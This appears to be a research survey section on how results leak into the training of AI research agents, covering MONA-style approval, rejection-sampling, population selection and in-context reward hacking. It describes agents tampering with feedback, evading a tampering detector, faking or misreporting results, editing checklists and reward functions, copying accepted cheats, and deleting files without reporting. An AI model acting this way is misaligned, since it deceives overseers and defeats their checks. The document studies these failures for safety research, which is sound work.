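Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes and collected an average true reward of 1.0. Short-sighted training on approval of the action taken reduced tampering to 18% with a policy gradient and 26% with Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action. These agents tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't seek them out. Decoupling reduced the rates further, to 6% and 12%, with true rewards of 13.7 and 11.9.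 An agent whose feedback was out of reach also registered 6%, with a reward of 14.8, so about 6% is probably the rate of accidental knocks.

The researchers also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty from a trained tampering detector. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes.

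These results are averages of two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts the score by the same amount whatever the agent asks about. An edit to the evaluation script that takes 0.1 off every loss nearly satisfies this assumption. But decoupled approval gives no guarantee against faking a result with a badly tuned baseline, because that makes the new schedule in particular look better, and an overseer who has seen the comparison will think better of any proposal to keep using that schedule.

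### When the overseer is itself a trained model

A lab that trains an agent on millions of steps will need a model to provide most of the approval. Nathan Heath tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the grid task in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. He trained two small classifiers on steps sampled from past episodes. One estimated the chance that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

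In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. This was a small pilot, with 1,536 training steps against about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. Heath thinks the agent was probably undertrained, and points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. The pilot therefore doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe, or that using one has to reduce performance so much.

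Past results can also shape training through a learned overseer. Heath's classifiers could disapprove of blocking the camera because their training data labeled those episodes as hacks. In real research, some faked results would go undetected and be labeled as successes, and the overseer would learn to approve of the steps that led to them. This could happen even if the overseer never saw the result of the experiment it was judging.

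In a brief discussion of automated science, Heath argues that an overseer who judges experiments by statistical significance brings back the pressure that produces false discoveries. He adds that an overseer who checks only whether the agent followed a preregistered plan may restrict the agent too much for it to discover anything.

### Keeping the runs that succeeded

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a standard way to train language-model agents. The developer has a model attempt each task several times, discards the attempts that failed, and trains the model to imitate the rest. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and it involves no explicit reward. But at the start of a round, the gradient for imitating the successful runs is

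$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid \text{success}\big] = \frac{1}{P(\text{success})}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ adds up the log-probabilities of the agent's actions. The right-hand side is the policy gradient for an outcome reward, multiplied by a constant.

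With the earlier figures, the agent fakes 5% of the time, and 60% of fakes pass the filter, compared with 20% of honest runs. Fakes then make up $0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19)$, or about 14%, of the runs that the developer keeps. If the model imitates the kept runs perfectly, each round triples the odds of faking, because a fake is three times as likely as an honest run to pass the filter. The model therefore fakes 14% of the time after one round, 32% after two and 59% after three.

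Filtering by success also discards much honest work. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports that in 20 failed runs read by hand, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. The paper's method uses a second model to mark the individual steps of failed runs, so that the agent can learn from the good ones. For a research agent, the good steps might include a well-tuned baseline and an accurate report of a failure. Removing the fakes from the successful runs would require a similar check.

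Keeping only the single best run is a more severe filter. Suppose the developer runs the agent 16 times on a task, and each run independently fakes its result with probability 0.05. A fake can report any number, so suppose it always scores highest. The kept run is then honest only if all 16 are:

$$P(\text{kept run is fake}) = 1 - 0.95^{16} = 0.56$$

The figure is 19% with 4 runs and 96% with 64. A checker that removed 40% of fakes would reduce the 56% only to 39%. If the developer trains on the kept runs in the 56% case, more than half of the training examples show a habit that appeared in 5% of the agent's work.

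If the developer publishes the best run and trains on nothing, the agent is no more likely to fake results in its next episode, but the published result is still fake 56% of the time. Best-of-N sampling in Si and colleagues' project also involved no training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the related point that best-of-N sampling optimises an imperfect measure even after training has ended.

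### Evolutionary search and the choice of a checkpoint

In evolutionary search, a program varies the candidates that have scored best so far, tests the variations and repeats. A trick that raises a candidate's score passes to that candidate's descendants, even if no language model's weights change. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works this way on computer programs, with a language model writing the variations. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use it for mathematics, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user had a program that defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. A second AI agent checks the task for known loopholes before each search. The study found this useful, but new hacks still commonly appeared during the search.

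One precaution is to measure success on something hidden from the search. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research system that also modifies its own software, agents try to raise a public score, but the final score comes from hidden test cases or hidden random seeds. This exposes candidates that have only adapted to the visible cases. Tasks with an exact checker lack this protection because their public and final scores are the same. The system's developers report four incidents of specification gaming, in which a candidate satisfied the literal wording of the task without achieving its purpose.

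Selection on scores doesn't always make hacking more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote a research agent's software and kept versions according to a numeric grade. The researchers then tested three agents from the resulting lineage on a different kind of task, writing fast low-level code for graphics processors. The starting agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 test cases, a later one in 39% and the last in 32%, which is still high. The researchers don't know which rewrites were responsible for the decline. It is consistent with the arithmetic above, since the odds of faking rise only when fakes outscore honest work on the measure used for selection. If the grade is hard to fake, the search may favour agents that do the task as intended.

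Developers also select on outcomes when they choose which version of a model to release. Training produces a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), and a developer who used a result-neutral reward might still pick the checkpoint whose experiments succeeded most often. With the running figures, an agent that fakes with probability $p$ appears to succeed at a rate of $0.2(1-p) + 0.6p = 0.2 + 0.4p$. A checkpoint that fakes 5% of the time scores 0.22, and an otherwise identical one that fakes 10% of the time scores 0.24. Over 100 episodes, the standard error of each score is about 0.04, so the choice between them is nearly random. Over 10,000 episodes it is about 0.004, so the more precise measurement leads the developer to pick the checkpoint that fakes more almost every time.

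Choosing once between a few checkpoints has a limited effect, because it can only select among differences that already exist. Repeated rounds of selection and further training can make a behaviour common even if it was rare in every early version.

### Selection can undo short-sighted training

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how repeated selection affects systems whose training was supposed to ignore the future. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the score, and revealed if the learning method would pick up that behaviour. Short-sighted training can hide an incentive without removing it, and a change to the training procedure can then reveal it.

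They tested this with a simple game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **It defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **It cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward on the current move by 0.5 and lowers it on the next by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A policy gradient that counts only the current reward should therefore teach the agent to defect, and it did. Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice of current reward for a later one, which can include undesirable behaviour such as leaving a baseline badly tuned.

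The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of an agent learn in parallel. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and slightly changes the training settings. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but many populations now learned to cooperate. An agent that cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so its score includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the program compares agents. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons strengthened the effect, and it appeared even when the program compared agents after every move.

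A lab could easily do the same thing to research agents by training several with MONA and periodically replacing those whose experiments are least impressive with copies of the others. Because the lab compares the agents over the whole episode, an agent that rigs its baselines is more likely to survive and be copied, even though MONA never rewarded the rigging.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves the agents between copies of the environment so that one agent's sacrifice benefits the next agent to arrive. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and a comparison after every move. Context swapping didn't work well in a more complex simulation of a news service. For research agents, a rough equivalent would be to have one agent set up the experiment and another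 run it, and to score them separately.

Methods other than selection can also reveal a hidden incentive. In three of five runs, Q-learning without a population settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it was supposed to count only the current reward. The agent rarely changed its behaviour, so its current move usually matched its previous one, and Q-learning wrongly attributed the benefit of the previous move to the current one.

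### Notes and lessons carried between episodes

Many agents keep a record that survives from one episode to the next. Systems such as ReasoningBank, FLEX and ACE store lessons as text without changing the weights. Whether a fake result can spread depends on what the agent writes in the record. If the record lists every experiment with its code and loss, the agent can later see how it got 3.20 and may notice the edited script. If the record is a list of tips that worked, the agent may find "score the model on short passages" among them and start a later episode with the trick already in its context, which makes it more likely to use the trick. A developer who finds the note can delete it, which is much easier than removing a habit from a model.

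Developers can also move such lessons into the weights. In Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Distillation*, an agent reviews its run at intervals or after a failure, picks the step where things went wrong and writes a short lesson. The program then restores the situation before that step, and the agent chooses again with the lesson in its context. Finally, the training program removes the lesson and trains the model to make the new choice anyway. If $h$ is the history before the mistake, $q$ the task and $a'$ the revised action, the loss is

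$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid h, q)\big]$$

In the running example, the agent reads a loss curve, writes that the learning rate dropped too early, and goes back and moves the drop. After training, it would tend to put the drop later on its first attempt. Removing the written lesson from the training examples seems to help. When Ge and colleagues removed such lessons, a model solved 78.4% of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 72.0% when they left them in.

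This loss contains no reward, and as defined it doesn't require the new choice to have succeeded. The outcome still influences training, because the agent wrote the lesson after seeing how the run went. An agent that takes 3.20 at face value may write that the edited script helped and should come earlier, and training would then reinforce the edit. An agent that recognises that the number is fake could write the opposite lesson. The agent therefore acts as its own overseer and gives itself hindsight approval.

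Ge and colleagues also select on outcomes directly. To stop the model from forgetting what it can do, they train it to imitate successful runs at the same time. In a version that alternates with reinforcement learning, they also reinforce the lessons that eventually led to success. A developer who wanted a result-neutral version would have to drop or replace both parts, though some of the benefit might survive. On a set of simulated science tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.3% over 128 attempts with imitation of successful runs alone, and 72.0% with the lessons added. The researchers didn't report a score for the lessons alone in that comparison, and they started from a model already trained with an outcome reward.

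### Using results as something to predict

A result can also enter training as a fact for the model to learn. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) presents two methods that use the consequences of an agent's actions without any reward. Both start from expert demonstrations, which pair each situation $s$ with the action the expert took. In each situation, the model proposes several alternative actions, and the program carries them out and records what happens next. For example, entering an invalid date on a website might produce an error message.

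In the first method, implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the next situation $s'$ from the current one and the alternative action $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

It then learns to imitate the expert, using the same weights. In the second method, self-reflection, the model sees what followed the expert's action and what followed its own, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. Training teaches it to produce the explanation and then the expert's action.

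The researchers tested both methods on eight benchmarks with three small models, and both did better than imitation alone in every case. The table gives the success rates for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Imitation alone | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
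| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |

On unfamiliar household tasks, world modelling raised the same model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%. The improvement appears to come from the observed consequences. When the model had to explain the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its score on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. When it was trained only to prefer the expert's actions to its own, it reached 53.1% before the training collapsed.

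World modelling doesn't penalise an agent for predicting failure. An agent that gives "no improvement" an 80% chance and is right has a loss of $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$, the same as if it had correctly given an improvement an 80% chance. Overestimating the chance of success raises the average loss. If one schedule in five works, an agent that always forecasts a 20% chance of success has an average loss of 0.50, while one that always forecasts 60% has an average loss of 0.84.

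Training also doesn't directly reinforce faking a success. In the formula, the action $a$ is to the right of the bar, so training changes what the model predicts will follow the action, not how often it takes it. If the agent edits the script and the script prints 3.20, the model learns that such edits are followed by a loss of 3.20, which is true. Self-reflection passes the test for a different reason, which is that it always trains the model towards the expert's action, even when an alternative turned out better. Zhang and colleagues found that this became a problem when they compared many alternatives at once, because some of the alternatives also led to success.

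The protection isn't complete. The same weights produce the predictions and the actions, so a model that has learned what faking achieves may be better at it if something else leads it to fake. Outcomes may also influence training through the demonstrations, if somebody chose them because they succeeded. And when Zhang and colleagues added a stage of ordinary reinforcement learning on three of the benchmarks, the models that had used early experience ended up performing better than those that had only imitated. A developer might well want that extra stage, which would restore the outcome reward.

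An agent that gets credit for choosing experiments it can predict also has an incentive to choose ones with predictable results. Even a perfect forecaster has an average prediction loss of 0.50 on the schedule with a 20% chance of success, compared with 0.06 on a hopeless schedule with a 1% chance and zero on a rigged script that always prints 3.32. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because the model proposes its alternatives before training starts, and the prediction loss gives it no credit for proposing easy ones. Rewarding the whole episode for forecast accuracy would remove that protection.

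Selection can reveal this incentive as well. In another test, Krueger and colleagues had a system predict two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best forecast for each was zero. But if the system forecast more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became exactly zero on the next round. This false forecast adds about 0.25 to the squared error but removes the variance of the other number, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25. Systems given ordinary training did not learn to make the false forecast, but large groups under population-based training often did. In the simulated news service, where the system predicted which articles people would click, population-based training gave more accurate predictions and also changed the readers' interests more. A lab that kept whichever research agents forecast their own results best would be applying the same kind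 of selection, and would tend to end up with agents that run experiments whose results they can already predict.

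## Gaming by models that only see their scores

If results never change an agent's weights, training gives the agent no incentive to fake them. But it may still fake them because its instructions say to get the loss as low as possible, or because earlier training on other tasks left it with a habit of trying to improve any score it can see. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in models with fixed weights that can see their scores, and have found many cases of it.

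### Incentives and goals

An incentive, in the sense of the MONA theorem, is a property of the training procedure. An agent has a goal if, for whatever reason, it picks actions during an episode that tend to bring about some result. The agent in autoresearch has no training incentive to lower the validation loss, but its instructions give it that goal. Editing the evaluation script would also lower the loss that the script prints, so an agent that takes its instructions literally enough has a reason to fake the result.

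In the earlier notation, the probability that the agent fakes its next result is $\pi_\theta(\text{fake} \mid h_t)$. Results can raise this probability by changing $h_t$, while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Suppose the agent fakes 5% of the time at the start of an episode. After ten failed schedules in a row, it might fake 30% of the time. The rate would drop back to 5% in the next episode, unless the agent carried its notes over.

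Researchers call gaming of this kind in-context reward hacking. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, define it with two ratings that a person could give the agent's work. Let $u$ be the instruction and $\tau_t$ everything the agent has done and seen up to step $t$. If $R_h$ rates how helpful the work is and $R_s$ how safe it is, in-context reward hacking means that

$$R_h(u, \tau_t) > R_h(u, \tau_1) \quad \text{and} \quad R_s(u, \tau_t) < R_s(u, \tau_1)$$

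The agent has got better at the task since the first step, and its conduct has got worse. Neither rating trains anything.

### Early demonstrations

Pan and colleagues described the problem in 2024. According to Wan and colleagues, Pan's team asked GPT-4 to make its tweets more engaging over several rounds, and the tweets became more toxic. An agent built on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to finish a task.

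Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task with four models. Toxicity tended to rise in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. Random drift would produce a rise in about half of runs, so the effect on GPT-3.5 was slight. When they had GPT-4 first list safety constraints and then search for tweets that met them, the share of its runs with rising toxicity fell to 37%. A nastier tweet may really get more attention, so nothing in this task is fake. The experiment shows a model pursuing a measure at the expense of something its instructions left out.

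*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to faked research. In its main task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to make it look as if it had completed research tasks that it hadn't. After each attempt, the model saw its reward and, if the reward was low, was asked to reflect on how to do better. It then tried again with all of this still in its context.

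Given a single attempt, gpt-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 trials. With feedback and reflection, it edited the checklist in 2% of 512 runs. Extra attempts alone can't explain the difference, because zero cases in 10,000 trials means the rate per attempt is almost certainly below 0.03%, and ten attempts at that rate would produce an edit in only about 0.3% of runs. The other three models went from almost never gaming the task to gaming it in up to 97% of runs, and the more capable ones needed fewer rounds.

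The task is a harsh test because no honest attempt could score well, yet the model was repeatedly prompted for a better score. McKee-Reid and colleagues also note that the models weren't always being deceptive. Sometimes a model tried to carry out the unfinished items, despite instructions that it was too late to do so.

The researchers then fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on only the successful attempts from a series of such tasks, so the training data was selected by outcome. In two of three repetitions, the resulting model occasionally edited its own reward function in a new task, which never happened when the training examples came from single attempts. A model can first find a trick through feedback in its context, and training can then reinforce it.

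### Following a test that is wrong

Feedback can also mislead an agent that isn't trying to cheat. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in programming. The model writes a program, reads one of the public tests that the program failed, and revises the program, for up to eight rounds. The researchers made the feedback misleading by swapping the expected answers of two public tests for each problem, so that a correct program would fail both. They measured accuracy on hidden tests, which were all correct.

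All six models in the experiment, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over the rounds. Claude's accuracy kept falling, although it kept rising on the original problems with correct tests. In one example, a model's first program passed all 16 hidden tests. After the model received one of the wrong tests, it changed the program to pass that test, and the new program failed most of the hidden ones.

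Crude tricks, such as hard-coding the expected answer for a particular input, were fairly rare. For most models, between 40% and 70% of the errors came from the model reinterpreting the problem so that the incorrect test seemed to make sense. This looks more like misplaced trust in the test than dishonesty. A research agent could do the same with a faulty evaluation script and sincerely report an improvement that wasn't there.

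Chen and colleagues also trained two small models by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the share of hidden tests each program passed. Training made the models more accurate on ordinary problems but also easier to mislead. An AI judge counted 61 hacks before training and 196 after for one model, and 229 before and 855 after for the other, Qwen3 8B.

This training was short-sighted in that each program earned credit only for its own score. Because that score came from correct tests, the training didn't reward the models for passing incorrect ones. It probably taught them to rely on feedback that was nearly always right.

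When the researchers added examples with wrong feedback to the training, the counts fell to 119 and 85. Over eight rounds, Qwen3 8B gained 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on the problems with misleading tests, whereas the version trained without those examples had dropped from 47.0% to 41.4%. The model trained with them did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, apparently because it had become too reluctant to accept correct feedback. The training still rewarded outcomes, so outcome rewards can also teach a model to resist misleading results, provided the reward comes from a measure the model can't see or influence.

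### An automated researcher with unlimited scoring

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents at Anthropic a score to raise on a real research problem, which was how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The researchers chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are.

In the main version, the labels recorded which of two chatbot replies was better. A model with half a billion parameters supplied error-prone labels, and the agents had to use them to train a model with four billion. The score was the performance gap recovered:

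$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's performance} - \text{weak teacher's performance}}{\text{performance after training on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's performance}}$$

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about \$18,000. Each agent began with a different research direction and worked in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), but the agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Agents could submit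 predictions without limit.

Besides checking their ideas on the server, some agents trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. The agents also worked out some of the hidden labels from how the score moved when they changed their predictions.

On two other sets of problems, the agents found ways to avoid the research question. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so the agents could label answers without the weak teacher. In programming, they ran the code or guessed whether a solution was correct from signs of which model had written it. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

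Capping the number of submissions suppressed the tricks only when the cap was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. The learning-rate example helps explain why. Suppose the schedule doesn't change and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01 around an average of 3.30. The best of 100 runs will average about 3.275 and the best of 10 about 3.285, so cutting the submissions by 90% removes only about 40% of the false improvement.

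The method behind the 0.97 also beat the human-tuned methods on the mathematics and programming problems, so the score was not purely a product of such tricks. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their own implementation was partly to blame. The researchers couldn't tell from the score alone which part of an improvement was real, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

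Nobody trained Opus 4.6 on the PGR during the project. The agents pursued it because the researchers had set it as the objective, because of something in the model's earlier training, or both.

### Copying a cheat that passed

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that separated some of the influences on a model with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade the agent to tamper with the test or tailor its code to it, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

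Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate rose sharply when Vaid added a sentence saying that the system labelled a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents with an empty record of earlier work, 30 of 68 cheated with this sentence and 4 of 68 without it. The sentence contained no promises, and the rule against cheating still applied.

Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer judged the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

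Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission. In their written reasoning, agents often justified copying the cheat by noting that it had been accepted. A cheat in the record also shows how to pass a test that no honest program can pass, which would explain why rejecting the cheat doesn't make it harmless.

Much of the effect disappeared when the context was removed. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. A developer could therefore undo much of the damage by starting a new episode.

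The models also behaved very differently with the same material in their context, so differences in their training must be part of the explanation. When its context included an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the 94% isn't an estimate for models in general.

### What the models had already learned

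Nearly all of these models had probably learned from outcome rewards or human ratings before the experiments began. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) points out that developers of leading models typically use reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of reward in the finished model. A model that games a score in its context might be following its instructions, but it might also be doing what earned rewards in earlier tasks, where a program checked its answers.

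Changing the instructions is one way to tell these explanations apart, and the results are mixed. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about acceptance had a large effect. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* also reports that small changes in wording made a large difference in four simple scenarios. But on one task in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 70% with a request not to reward hack. If the goal had come only from the original instructions, these requests should have made more difference.

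Comparisons between models also suggest that earlier rewards matter. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases the rate of gaming. In early 2025, Palisade Research asked models to beat a chess program that was much too strong for them. TIME reported that o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, two of the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, sometimes hacked the game without prompting, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so only when researchers nudged them. The newer models were also more capable, so this comparison alone can't show that the training caused the difference.

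Models trained on one kind of cheating can start to cheat in other ways. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on minor hacks became more willing to use hacks that caused serious harm and evaded oversight. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

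In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tracked this tendency through a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They taught versions from different stages of the run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work in all of them, such as seeking reward.

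A research agent built on such a model could therefore inherit the model's reward-seeking, even if its developers gave it a reward for research that didn't depend at all on the results.

### The missing control

To separate these causes, researchers would need a capable model that had never been trained with outcome rewards on any task. They could make two research agents from one base model, which has learned only to predict text. They would train one agent with outcome rewards on programming and mathematics, and teach the other the same skills by having it imitate worked examples. Both agents would then do the same research tasks with fixed weights and a visible score.

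If the agent trained by imitation gamed the score as often as the other agent, its instructions and the text it learned from would be enough to explain the behaviour. If it hardly ever did, earlier outcome rewards would be the more likely cause. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate would take about 430 runs of each agent, which would need much less compute than training them.

No published study seems to have trained an agent only by imitation, shown it its scores, and measured how often it games them. Such a study would be hard to do properly. Choosing only successful examples for the agent to imitate would let outcomes influence the training, and examples written by another AI system could pass on that system's habits. The agent might also be less skilled than one trained with rewards, so a low rate of gaming could mean only that it couldn't find ways to game the scores.

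Older models are a partial substitute for the missing control. McKee-Reid and colleagues saw gaming in gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini. Vaid found that having a cheat accepted also made Llama-3.1-8B cheat more, and that model came out before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning for reasoning. This suggests that a model doesn't need such training to pick up a trick from its context. The substitute is only partial because developers had trained all of these models to give answers that people rate highly.

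### Cheating rates in late 2026

Rates of reward hacking vary widely among current models. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public set of safety benchmarks that includes one for reward hacking. It reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

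TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model tested, and 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Other benchmarks give different figures for the same models. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 was again among the most honest, but it cheated 11% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next-best model cheated 39% of the time, and Grok 78%. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI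 also reports that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked.

A benchmark that counts only successful cheating will miss models that try to cheat and fail. When the evaluation organisation METR looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3, it began with suspiciously high scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that reading every run on three groups of tasks turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed.

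Gray Swan says models often learn reward hacking in training. But none of these benchmarks varies the training, so their figures can't show how much of the cheating comes from outcome rewards. The low rates do show that a model can go through a lot of reinforcement learning and still rarely cheat on such tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar spread of rates among 13 earlier models, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for the worst.

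### Results without a score

A developer might try to reduce gaming by showing the agent its loss curves, logs and error messages while withholding the final score. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on research agents, but several of the experiments above tested something similar.

Vaid removed the signs of approval one at a time. With both the labels and the sentence about acceptance in place, 81 of 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat. Removing only the labels lowered this to 74, and removing only the sentence lowered it to 68. In a separate experiment with neither, most agents (54 of 84) still copied it. The agents could also still run the visible tests, which gave them a kind of score.

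Seeing a result can encourage cheating even when the result conveys no approval. When Vaid showed agents a record of six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% of the agents cheated, compared with none of those shown an empty record. In *COBALT*, the model saw one failed test at a time and never its overall pass rate, but the wrong tests still misled it.

Leaving out the objective doesn't solve the problem either. Çağatan and Zhao put four models in small grid worlds without telling them the goal. In one world, a shortcut through a hazardous area raises the reward the agent observes but lowers a hidden safety score. All four models preferred the shortcut. This is weak evidence of cheating, since nobody had told the models that the area was off limits. Stating the goal helped in a boat race where a model could collect reward without completing laps. One model's hidden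 score rose from −9 to 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps.

Early trials by Wen and colleagues give one reason to think an agent could do without some of its scores. Agents that could read training logs were able to recover from failures that an evolutionary search, which saw only the score, would have abandoned. But the observations were informal, and the agents had the score as well as the logs.

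For a research agent, the validation loss is both the score and the main evidence about whether the schedule works, so hiding it altogether would defeat the purpose of the experiment. The developer could instead ask the agent to find out whether the new schedule lowers the loss. That agent has finished its task whether the answer is 3.32 or 3.27, while an agent told to lower the loss has succeeded only if the answer is 3.27. The developer could also hide the final measurement, as *Infinity Machine* does, but a hidden test may not catch every shortcut. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics and programming problems, the agents' shortcuts also worked on test data that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training data.

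## Rewarding an accurate report rather than a good result

An agent usually writes its report as its last action in an episode. Suppose the new schedule gave a loss of 3.32 and the agent reports 3.27. This misreporting takes a single step, so MONA, which stops credit from passing between steps, can't prevent it.

An overseer who reads only the report may reward a false report more than an honest one. In the example of the badly tuned baseline, the overseer gave 0.8 to a report of a clean improvement and 0.5 to a report of unclear results. If the agent misreports 5% of its failed experiments, this preference raises the log-odds of misreporting by $0.0475 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.014$ in an average update. The overseer's score is still an outcome reward, even though it doesn't use the measured loss, because it is higher when the experiment appears to have succeeded, and the agent decides how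 the experiment appears.

Reviewers who see only the text do let such claims through. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which ten of 37 AI-written manuscripts passed automated review. Human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted papers.

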